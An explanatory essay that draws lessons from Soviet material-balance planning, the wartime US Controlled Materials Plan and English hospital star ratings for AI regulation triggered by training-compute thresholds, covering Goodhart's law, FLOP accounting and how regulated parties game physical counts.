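# What the failures of economic planning in physical units suggest about AI rules set in compute

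## What it means to govern by physical quantities

A physical-unit rule sets rights or duties by a physical count, such as tons, joules or arithmetic operations, rather than by a price or anyone's judgement of effects. Soviet planners, for example, allocated steel by the ton and judged factories by the tons they produced. American officials allocated metals in a similar way during the Second World War. China has set energy targets for its provinces, and Western governments have restricted exports of computers according to how fast they calculate. Since 2023, a few governments have also written rules for artificial intelligence that depend on how much arithmetic a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust the numbers inside it until it does its task well.

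The physical quantity is almost always a proxy for what the government cares about, which is harder to measure. A planner who counts tons of steel wants useful steel goods, and an AI regulator who counts operations wants to find the models that could do serious harm. Most of the trouble with physical-unit rules arises because the count is an imperfect measure of what the government wants, and because people change their behavior once the count matters to them.

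### Why officials count, and what the count leaves out

An inspector can weigh coal or read an electricity meter, and a second inspector will get the same result. A factory manager can dispute the quality of the factory's output much more easily than its weight.

The case for counting compute, the usual word for computation as a resource, is similar. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can easily estimate the compute for a training run before it begins. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. Tests of what a model can do come later and are harder to carry out. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a rule based on compute falls mainly on firms that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for danger,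 and accept that some models trained with a lot of it will be harmless and some trained with little will be harmful.

A simple count adds together unlike things. In a total by weight, an extra ton of rails makes up for a missing ton of surgical needles. Prices have faults too, but a total by price would count the needles for more, because buyers pay more per ton for them. The error from counting by weight stays small while the mix of goods stays the same, but grows once somebody has both the power and a reason to change the mix.

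Like rails and needles, computing operations vary in size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts for as much as one on 32-bit numbers, which are four times as long. This rule is crude but probably defensible, because weighting operations by precision would give everyone one more thing to argue about.

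### Three uses of a number

A government can use a count to allocate a resource, to reward or cap an amount, or to trigger closer scrutiny. All three uses give the regulated party some reason to distort the count, but the direction and strength of the incentive differ a good deal.

Under allocation, officials divide a limited stock of steel, electricity or chips among the applicants who want it. An applicant gains by overstating its needs. It loses little by asking for too much if it does not pay the full value of what it receives, but asking for too little may stop its production line. If applicants expect the office to trim every request, even an honest applicant has to pad its own. The office has little other information about what applicants need, so if the stated needs are wrong, the steel goes to the wrong place.

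When a rule rewards a larger count, the regulated party gains by producing whatever raises the count at the lowest cost. If this year's result also sets next year's target, the party gains by holding back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Under a cap, the party gains by recording less, for instance by moving the activity to a place where nobody measures it or into a form that the definition doesn't cover. The strictest cap is a ceiling, a threshold that nobody may cross. The gain from evading a ceiling is as large as the value of whatever lies beyond it, which may be enormous for a profitable product.

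A trigger is a threshold above which extra duties or scrutiny begin. Crossing it is lawful, but a regulated party can avoid paperwork, tests and delay by staying below it, or appearing to. The incentive to do so is limited by the burden of those duties, so a firm is unlikely to make a valuable product much worse just to avoid filing a report.

A trigger can also work with a less accurate measure. If it flags something harmless, officials inspect it and let it go, so the only loss is an unnecessary inspection. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, then studying the model more closely, including testing its capabilities, to decide which safety measures its developer must take. This arrangement can miss dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. It also depends on the duties above the threshold staying moderate. If they are so heavy that no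 firm will take them on, the threshold is in practice a ceiling on compute.

### What pressure does to a number

In the 1970s, economists and psychologists noticed that measures tend to become unreliable when authorities use them for control. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated what is now called Goodhart's law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. His original wording, which Takeda and Ueda quote, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

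*Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in Goodhart, 1984) describes the new approach to monetary policy that the British authorities adopted in 1971. Goodhart and other economists at the Bank of England had found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since it could supposedly steer the money supply through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank watched most closely, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some borrowers could apparently profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Other countries had similar trouble, and the measure that the central bank had picked as its guide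 nearly always failed worst.

Goodhart later described the law as a jocular footnote, and it rests on a limited set of observations. Most people know a blunter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, trace this wording to Strathern in 1997. It omits Goodhart's "tend to", which matters for judging physical-unit rules because only a tendency leaves room for rules that work.

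Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came to a similar view in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it monitors. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where superiors judged departments by this rate, some officers distorted it by not recording complaints until they had solved them. The use of the rate also corrupted justice, because burglars caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably never committed.

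Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. Campbell's explanation was that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had been little used until recently. If he was right, the consequences attached to a number may matter more than how well officials guard it, which is a point in favour of triggers with modest consequences.

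*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a formal account of one cause of the pattern that Goodhart and Campbell described. In its model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker has a single pool of attention, and giving more of it to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. A stronger reward for the measurable task therefore makes the worker try harder at that task and draws effort away from the tasks that nobody can measure. For example, when a factory pays by the piece, workers make more pieces, but the quality falls and they neglect the machines.

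Even if an employer can measure one task perfectly, the best reward for it shrinks as the competing tasks become harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, provided workers will do a decent job without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind the debate over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing in order to drill whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer can reduce the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, or by restricting what workers do with their time instead of rewarding them for results.

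The result applies most directly to rewards. A rule that uses the count as a trigger does not reward a high count, and it diverts only the effort that firms near the threshold put into making their counts look smaller.

### Gaming and drift

A number can stop serving its purpose because people game it or because circumstances change. Gaming means changing behaviour to improve the number without serving its purpose. For example, if an airline limits cabin bags to ten kilograms, a traveller with a twelve-kilogram bag can move some books into coat pockets, pass the scale and put the books back, without changing the weight the aircraft carries.

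Drift occurs when the link between a proxy and what it stands for weakens without anyone trying to evade the rule. For decades shoppers judged the brightness of a light bulb by its watts, although watts measure the power it draws. A housing association that banned outdoor bulbs above 60 watts in 1990 would have kept outdoor lighting dim. LEDs, developed for unrelated reasons, now give the light of an old 60-watt bulb on about nine watts, so a resident can obey the ban and still install a much brighter light than it was meant to allow.

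Gaming and drift need different remedies. Tighter definitions and audits help against gaming, but only revising the threshold helps against drift, because the readings are already accurate. British broad money suffered from both. The breakdown after 1971 was closer to drift, since banks were competing for customers and not trying to manipulate the statistic. Gaming followed when the Bank of England limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and over the years banks learned to route business outside the count. After the Bank lifted the limit in the summer of 1980, much of that business came back, and broad money rose by nearly 5 per cent in a single month, more than double the Bank's forecast.

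*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant of four ways a proxy can fail. Deliberate evasion, in which an adversary games the measure, is only one of them. The gap between the proxy and the goal may also matter from the start, or the relationship between them may change at extreme values. Or the two may move together without one causing the other, so that changing the proxy does nothing for the goal.

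For training compute, Heim and Koessler expect drift to be the more persistent problem. Algorithmic efficiency is rising, meaning that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. They think gaming is harder, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker, less risky model. This argument is convincing for developers who actually use less compute, but less so for those who only report using less.

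### Counting operations

Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part in a format called floating-point. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on such numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the work done in a training run. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

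Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model, under a stated rule for what counts. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

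Meta's engineers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that their largest model has 405 billion parameters and that they trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The model dates from July 2024, so the total illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't indicate how large the biggest runs are today. It falls between two well-known legal thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

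An auditor can also check a compute figure from the hardware used, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. At 40 per cent of peak, 10,000 A100s would need about 50 weeks for the same total. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 per cent.

In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N in the formula counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

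Even with a correct formula, regulators must decide which computing to count. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten for training, the European Commission's guidelines count the computing behind all 100, unless the texts are publicly accessible. But developers may leave out the training of a "parent" model whose output they use to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the parent too, unless it was a free and open model from somebody else, because they fear developers will otherwise shift their work into whatever the rule exempts. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million and left out the cost of the stronger model that helped teach it.

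Heim and Koessler are more relaxed about such details. Compute in large training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a twofold error amounts to about six months of growth. That is a fair answer for a model far above a threshold, but for a model close to it, the choice of what to count can decide whether the extra duties apply.

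## Allocating materials by the ton in the Soviet Union and wartime America

The Soviet Union made the largest and longest attempt to run an economy in physical units. Its State Planning Committee, Gosplan, divided steel, coal, cement and hundreds of other goods among ministries and factories. During the Second World War, the United States allocated three metals in a similar way for about two years, with much less trouble. Because both governments allocated materials by quantity, they depended heavily on what applicants said they needed.

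### How Gosplan built a plan

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table that listed, in physical units, the sources and uses of one good. For steel, the sources were mills, imports and existing stocks, and the uses were the factories and building sites that needed it, exports, and additions to stock. Total sources had to equal total uses.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set a few broad goals. Gosplan turned these into control figures, which were provisional output targets for each industrial ministry, and the ministries divided them among their factories. The factories listed the inputs they would need, and the ministries sent the totals to Gosplan. Its staff compared the requests for each good with the expected supply and checked them against norms, standard amounts of input per unit of output that officials mostly inferred from past use. If requests for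 steel exceeded the supply, officials could cut the requests or raise the mills' target. But with a higher target the mills needed more coal, so the planned supply of coal no longer matched the demand and officials had to make another round of corrections.

This process took years. Сафронов (2021), in *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период*, a study of Gosplan's working practices under Brezhnev, uses archives to trace the five-year plan for 1971–1975. Work began in December 1967. In the spring of 1968 the department that had to reconcile everything cut the industries' requests for investment, and the industry departments replied that they could not reach their output targets with the smaller sums. The ministries received a draft only in April 1970. By March 1971 Gosplan had drawn up 235 material balances, and several important ones would not balance. Gosplan responded by having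 the government tell the ministries to promise more. The Politburo discussed the result in October 1971, more than nine months into the plan period.

Annual plans also ran late. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory 2003) reports that most metal plants got final approval of their 1937 plans in August or September of that year. Until then they worked from drafts, which almost any superior could change.

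### Two goods, worked through

The economist John Michael Montias analysed this method in a well-known article of 1959. Mathematically, the rounds of correction are successive approximations to the solution of a set of equations, and two goods are enough to show how they work. Suppose a ton of steel takes 0.6 tons of coal to make, and a ton of coal takes 0.1 tons of steel, in pit props and machinery. Final users, meaning everyone outside the two industries, want 100 tons of steel and 200 tons of coal. The right output levels satisfy both of these equations:

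steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

coal = 200 + 0.6 × steel

The planners start by ordering exactly what final users want. The mines then ask for 20 tons of steel and the mills for 60 tons of coal, so the planners raise the steel target to 120 tons and the coal target to 260. The higher targets create new requests, and so on.

| Pass | Steel ordered | Coal ordered | Steel left for final users | Coal left for final users |
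|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| 1 | 120 | 260 | 94 | 188 |
| 2 | 126 | 272 | 98.8 | 196.4 |
| 3 | 127.2 | 275.6 | 99.6 | 199.3 |
| Solution | 127.7 | 276.6 | 100 | 200 |

If the planners run out of time after the first pass, they will have ordered 120 tons of steel and 260 tons of coal. Making the coal takes 26 tons of steel, and making the steel takes 72 tons of coal. Final users therefore end up 6 per cent short of both goods, even if every mine and mill meets its target.

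Hurried planners can also close the gap on paper by understating how much coal steel requires. If they enter 0.5 tons of coal per ton of steel, the coal table balances at 260 tons without a second pass, and the mill managers discover the 12-ton shortage during the year.

Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, ran the same procedure on Soviet data for 1966, with the economy divided into 19 sectors. They started from targets with random errors, scaled so that total supply matched total demand. One pass reduced the imbalance to 22 per cent of its starting size, and a second to 3.5 per cent. This suggests that a few rounds should be nearly enough. But the model assumes that every sector reports its true needs promptly, and dividing an economy into only 19 sectors leaves out most of its detail.

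Manove and Weitzman also worked out which errors take longest to correct. They found that a rouble's worth of imbalance in metals mattered more than the same imbalance in any other sector, and over four times as much as in agriculture. They expected the worst problems with goods that pass through several industries before they are finished, because each change in output sets off a chain of others.

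### What the balances left out

Gosplan drew up balances for only a tiny fraction of the distinct goods the economy made. A common figure for 1973 is 1,943 goods, covering about 70 per cent of industrial production. Kushnirsky, an economist who worked at one of Gosplan's research institutes before emigrating, reports more than 2,000 balances for the 1981 annual plan in *Soviet Planning*. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), which draws on the economists Alec Nove and Peter Rutland, puts the number in an annual plan at just under 30,000. It also gives a total of about 12 million distinct goods, counted down to particular ball bearings and sizes of brown shoe. Even on the higher figure, there was only one balance for about every 400 goods.

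Planners coped by lumping goods together, which hid shortages. The balance for men's footwear could add up while shops had too many casual shoes and no work boots. Coal comes in grades that burn differently. Kushnirsky describes the government approving balances for coal as a whole and for the main coalfields, after which Gosplan filled in the grades. Rolled metal was probably the worst case, and planners argued for years about what a total in tons meant. A factory that could not get the right steel used whatever steel was available. This raised its costs and metal use and lowered the quality of its products, but the steel balance would not show any of these effects.

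### Padding, hoarding and priority

Soviet factory managers requested more materials than they needed because they feared that a shortage would stop production and cost them the bonuses tied to output targets. They also understated how much they could produce. Vladimir Kossov, the senior Gosplan official whom Сафронов interviewed, saw the same habit inside Gosplan, where specialists in each industry inflated that industry's requests for investment. Kossov attributed this to caution rather than corruption, since a request that was too low could leave a factory half built.

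It was common knowledge that requests for supplies were padded, but not by how much. In the 1930s the commissar for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that plants had met their production plans for years on 40 to 50 per cent of the supplies they had requested. Markevich and Gregory quote the ministry's head of supply, who would give one branch 100 units and another 90, then reverse the amounts the next quarter to see what happened: "we do this on the basis of feel; there is no explanation". When the country began to make motor vehicles, the ministry producing them requested nearly all of the first year's output for itself.

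More than 70 per cent of Soviet output went into making other goods, so one late delivery could stop several factories. An official supply order, or *naryad*, did not guarantee delivery, and Western economists compared it to a hunting licence. Managers therefore hoarded materials, made their own components, sometimes even screws, and employed unofficial agents called *tolkachi* (pushers) to nag, barter with and occasionally bribe suppliers. *Merchants and Mechanics* cites a study of engineering factories in which repair staff made up 38 per cent of the workforce, against 11 per cent in an American factory. The gap was due partly to poor equipment and partly to factories wanting to be able to make parts when deliveries failed. Hoarding made sense for each factory, but it left less for others and hid materials from planners, which gave every factory more reason to hoard.

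Planners dealt with shortages by withholding scarce goods from low-priority users, mostly in consumer industries, rather than by raising prices, as Susan Linz explains in *Material Balances*. In the two-good example, suppose the army is to get half of the 100 tons of steel meant for final users, but the planners stop after one pass, leaving only 94. If the army still gets its full 50 tons, civilians get 44, a shortage of 12 per cent instead of the 6 per cent they would face if both groups shared the shortfall equally.

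This is also how the system concentrated resources. In 1942, with much of its industry overrun or recently evacuated, the Soviet Union still built more tanks than Germany, from far less steel. It put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, and it matched the United States in long-range missiles while failing to supply food and housing reliably. Errors in the plan hardly mattered for a few goals that the leadership cared about and could check, because others bore the consequences. The economy as a whole did less well. Output per person grew by 116 per cent between 1953 and 1991, the same as in the United States, although a poorer country with old equipment should have found it easier to grow quickly.

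### Arithmetic, knowledge or incentives

In 1920, before Gosplan existed, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that such a system could not work, partly in answer to Otto Neurath's plan for an economy without money. If the state owns all the machines, land and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Officials can count the steel, labour and coal that a new railway would use, but they have no common unit for deciding whether those things would be worth more elsewhere. A material balance can show that there is enough steel for the railway, but it does not help officials decide whether to build it.

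Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of any good that ran short, lower the price of any that piled up, and tell managers to produce at the lowest cost given those prices. Lange later added that a computer could solve the underlying equations directly, in less than a second. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell took up this argument in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They pointed out that each product uses only a few others directly, which makes the equations far easier to solve than they look.

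If each of 12 million goods takes 100 others as direct inputs, one pass of the balancing procedure needs 1.2 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The Soviet planners had no computer that fast, and some of their errors certainly came from stopping the procedure early.

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, which he set out most fully in 1945, was that much of what a planner needs to know is local and short-lived, such as which machine is about to fail or which customer would accept a substitute. The people who know these things often could not write them down for a central office. In a market they don't have to, because when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users economise without knowing why it rose.

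In the Soviet Union, the people who had the knowledge also often gained by hiding it. In 1972 and 1973 Gosplan asked every ministry for its technical coefficients, the amount of each input per unit of output, to fill a large table of the kind a computer could solve. According to Kushnirsky, the ministries' institutes simply divided the inputs they had requested by the output they planned. The coefficients no longer applied whenever Gosplan changed a target, and Gosplan judged the exercise largely a failure. Any padding in the requests would also have gone into the table, and a faster computer would not have removed it.

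Cockshott and Cottrell would answer that modern planners could collect data automatically, from bar codes and stock-control systems, without asking managers. This would help considerably with hoarding. But a record of what a factory used last year includes whatever it wasted, and doesn't show what it could have done with a different process. Gosplan had the same trouble when it based norms on past use, because factories knew how the norms were set and took care not to appear too thrifty. Slow computation now looks like the weakest of the proposed causes. Dispersed knowledge and bad incentives both did real harm, and the Soviet evidence cannot fully separate them, since the manager who knew how much steel a plant needed also had a reason to exaggerate.

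A government would face this problem again if it divided a fixed stock of AI chips among laboratories according to how many they said they needed. A threshold on training compute would not create the problem in the same form, because a developer's supply of chips does not depend on how much compute it reports.

### How American priority ratings inflated

In 1940 and 1941 American officials gave each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to complete the higher-rated contracts first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains why the ratings soon stopped being useful for ranking contracts. An official who gave every contract the top rating, A-1, could not be blamed for a delay. The main contractors could pass ratings on to their subcontractors, and they also tended to choose A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a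 to A-1-j, and later it added higher ratings, up to AAA. By then an A-1 rating was only a "hunting license" for materials, a comparison economists also made for the Soviet *naryad*.

An official gives up nothing by issuing a priority rating, and the rating does not specify a quantity. Officials could therefore give top priority to orders for more steel than the mills could make, and they had no total from which to see that they had done so.

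The War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, tried to fix this in 1942 with the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material each one could buy. The list of materials was long, the staff was small and new, and some of the Board's officials opposed the plan. By autumn, Time magazine was describing it as strangled by its own red tape.

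### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker recruited by the Board, designed the replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan. The Board announced it in November 1942, tried it out from April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium.

Each claimant agency, such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal its programmes needed. There were seven agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) listed fourteen by August 1943. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment for the coming quarter. An agency that received less than it wanted had to cut its programmes. Each agency then divided its allotment among its main contractors and gave each one an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.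 A tank builder passed part of its allotment to the firm that made the turrets, which passed part of that to its own suppliers, until a firm sent the number to a mill with an order for metal. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the Board. Cheats faced a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

The chain did not suit firms that sold standard products to many kinds of customers. These firms applied directly to the War Production Board, whose *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) listed many classes of product and required a separate application for each.

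Unlike a rating, an allotment was a number of tons, so the Board could add up the allotments and compare the total with what the mills could produce. It also no longer had to know what a turret maker needed, because the tank builder decided that. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give these figures for the last quarter of 1943, with steel in millions of short tons and the other metals in millions of pounds:

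| Metal | Expected supply | Requested by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel | 2.41 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper-based alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

American agencies padded their requests much as Soviet ministries did. Their requests exceeded supply by 27 per cent for carbon steel and 31 per cent for copper, though some of the excess came from programmes that were too ambitious. The Aircraft Resources Control Office in Dayton, Ohio, in effect kept two sets of books. It overstated its need for certain aluminium parts, and when it got less than it requested, it left the aircraft schedule unchanged. The Board took about two quarters to bring the office's reported needs into line with production.

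In every row of the table, the agencies passed on less metal than they had received. Some may have been keeping a reserve. But if metal had been desperately short, contractors would have competed for every ticket. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the tickets were not worth very much, because by then the supply of metal nearly met demand at the official prices.

### What the plan achieved

For decades, most historians credited the plan with rescuing American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 book shaped this view, relied on annual figures, which look impressive. By the Board's own measure, munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices.

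The monthly figures, however, show that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested for when output growth changed, and found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition growth sped up in between, in February 1943, before even the trial period. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then fell because orders fell.

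There is weak evidence of a smaller benefit from rationing. The Maritime Commission's shipyards ran down their steel stocks until August 1943, which would fit with rationing discouraging hoarding, but the stocks then rose again. Output per hour in the same yards first peaked about 12 per cent above its level at the start of compulsory rationing, but most of that gain probably came from building the same ships repeatedly.

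This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge in production, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without it, since nobody knows how well the inflated ratings would have worked through 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think factories already running at full speed would have carried on, which is plausible but hard to test.

### Why it caused less trouble

The short list of materials is one likely reason. The Production Requirements Plan is a useful comparison because it failed only months earlier, under the same agency and with many of the same firms. It covered far more materials and left far more decisions to the Board. The new plan changed both, so it is difficult to say which mattered more, but together the changes greatly reduced what Washington had to know. Manove and Weitzman's result suggests that metals were a good choice for the short list, at least if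 American industry in 1943 resembled Soviet industry in 1966 in this respect.

Having a single aim probably mattered less. The aim of winning the war made it easier to refuse civilian users, as the missile and satellite programs did in Moscow. But the priority ratings had served the same aim and still collapsed, and sharing that aim did not stop the agencies from padding their requests.

It also helped that the American plan ended with the war. Soviet factories worked for decades under norms based on their own past use, so a manager who saved steel one year could expect less of it the next. The American plan did not last long enough for this kind of ratchet to do much damage, though the Dayton office shows that gaming soon began.

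Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain the American mobilisation mainly by profit. They compare it to the California gold rush, because the government offered generous terms and firms hurried to take them. After-tax corporate profits rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk. Prices mattered less than the gold rush comparison suggests, since the government had frozen many of them and often paid contractors their costs plus a fee. But firms could still choose their own suppliers and methods, and they earned more by delivering more.

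Firms could also profit under the priority ratings, so profits alone cannot explain why the new plan ran more smoothly. Most likely, profits led firms to supply enough metal to make rationing easy, and the plan was simple enough not to hinder production, while Gosplan never had either advantage for long.

American officials apparently thought the method was worth keeping. During the Korean War, Time reported, the National Production Authority introduced a plan of the same name for the same three metals, again to replace a confused system of priorities. The plan applied only to defence production, and civilian manufacturers had to compete for whatever metal was left.

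## Soviet output targets and how managers met them

Gosplan's plans also set what each factory had to produce, and the director's pay depended on meeting the target. Farms delivered food by weight, and a typical industrial plant had targets in tons, metres or pieces for its main products. The plant also had a headline target for gross output, the total value of everything it made at prices planners fixed in advance. Because those prices often stayed the same for years, gross output was close to a count of physical units, with each product weighted by its fixed price.

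Joseph Berliner, an American economist, interviewed Soviet emigrants about this system for a book published in 1957. According to his figures, cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent. Repeated failure could also damage a director's career. Directors therefore had far more to gain from the ton that completed the plan than from any other ton.

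### Heavy chandeliers and the giant nail

Writers on Soviet planning often describe a cartoon from the satirical magazine *Krokodil* in which a nail factory meets its monthly plan, set by weight, by making one gigantic nail. Retellings that treat the cartoon as a report about a real factory are wrong.

The documented cases are less extreme. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained publicly that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them in tons. The British economist Alec Nove collected similar complaints from the Soviet press. Sheet glass was too thick when the plan was in tons, and too thin when it was in square metres. In a decree of October 1965, which Kushnirsky quotes, the party and government admitted that plan targets "orient enterprises toward the achievement of quantitative results" and that enterprises were not held responsible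 enough for poor quality. Gross output also included unfinished goods, so a plant could meet its plan by starting many products and completing few.

These complaints are good evidence that the distortions happened, but officials and journalists had reason to pick glaring cases, so the complaints don't reliably show how much damage they did. A small example shows why the distortions were hard to avoid.

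Suppose a nail plant has 220 hours of labour a month. A ton of small nails takes three hours to make and a ton of large nails takes one. A kilogram contains 1,000 small nails or 100 large ones. Users want 60 tons of small nails and 40 tons of large ones, which would take all 220 hours.

| What the plant aims for | Small nails | Large nails | Total weight | Number of nails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users want | 60 t | 40 t | 100 t | 64 million |
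| The greatest weight | 0 | 220 t | 220 t | 22 million |
| The greatest number | 73.3 t | 0 | 73.3 t | 73.3 million |

The plant reports more than double the output users asked for when its target is set by weight, but it makes no small nails. When the target is a count, it makes 15 per cent more nails than users wanted, but no large ones. The count target does less damage in this example because users get all the small nails they wanted, but that result depends on the numbers chosen.

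A target in roubles does not solve the problem if planners fix the prices. If small nails cost exactly three times as much per ton as large ones, an hour of work adds the same value with either size, so the manager has no reason to prefer one mix to another. If they cost two and a half times as much, the plant makes only large nails, and at three and a half times it makes only small ones. In a market, the price of whichever size ran short would rise until somebody made it.

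Planners could set separate targets of 60 and 40 tons for the two sizes of nail, and they did something like this for important goods. But they could not do it for every size, grade and finish in the economy. Managers also had a reason to make less than 220 tons. A director with a target of 100 tons could make 100 tons of large nails in 100 hours and keep the other 120 hours in reserve.

### Three forms of gaming, with evidence from English hospitals

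Much of the best-measured evidence on this behaviour comes from a later and much milder system. From 2001 the British government rated each health service organisation in England from zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets and indicators. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this "targets and terror", compare it with Soviet planning, and look for three forms of gaming that were well documented in the Soviet Union.

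In the ratchet effect, managers hold back this year to keep next year's target low. Bevan and Hood quote Nove as saying that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Other researchers found clear ratchet effects in English health service cost targets during the 1990s.

Threshold effects arise because a fixed target gives those below it a reason to improve and those above it a reason to relax, so results cluster around the target. English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services still managed only about 40 per cent. Once the target counted heavily towards their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. However, services did not try to go far beyond 75 per cent. There were strong allegations that some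 had moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns, which raised the average but left rural patients waiting longer. This form of gaming is the easiest to imagine under a compute trigger, where training runs would cluster just below the threshold.

Output distortion means hitting the target at the expense of something that nobody counts. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target left out. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Hospitals also had to see emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients outside in queues of ambulances until they were sure of meeting the limit. Bevan and Hood also count falsified records as output distortion. Investigators found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services, and the distribution of times could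 show a suspicious spike at eight minutes.

Trying to reduce one of these effects can make another worse. If controllers set each hospital's target from its own past results, good hospitals can no longer coast, but every hospital has more reason to hold back, because better results would raise its next target. A single national target weakens this ratchet effect but lets good hospitals coast, so more results crowd around the target.

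The targets also did a lot of good. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody waiting for a planned hospital admission in England had waited over a year, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. LSE quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the approach worked.

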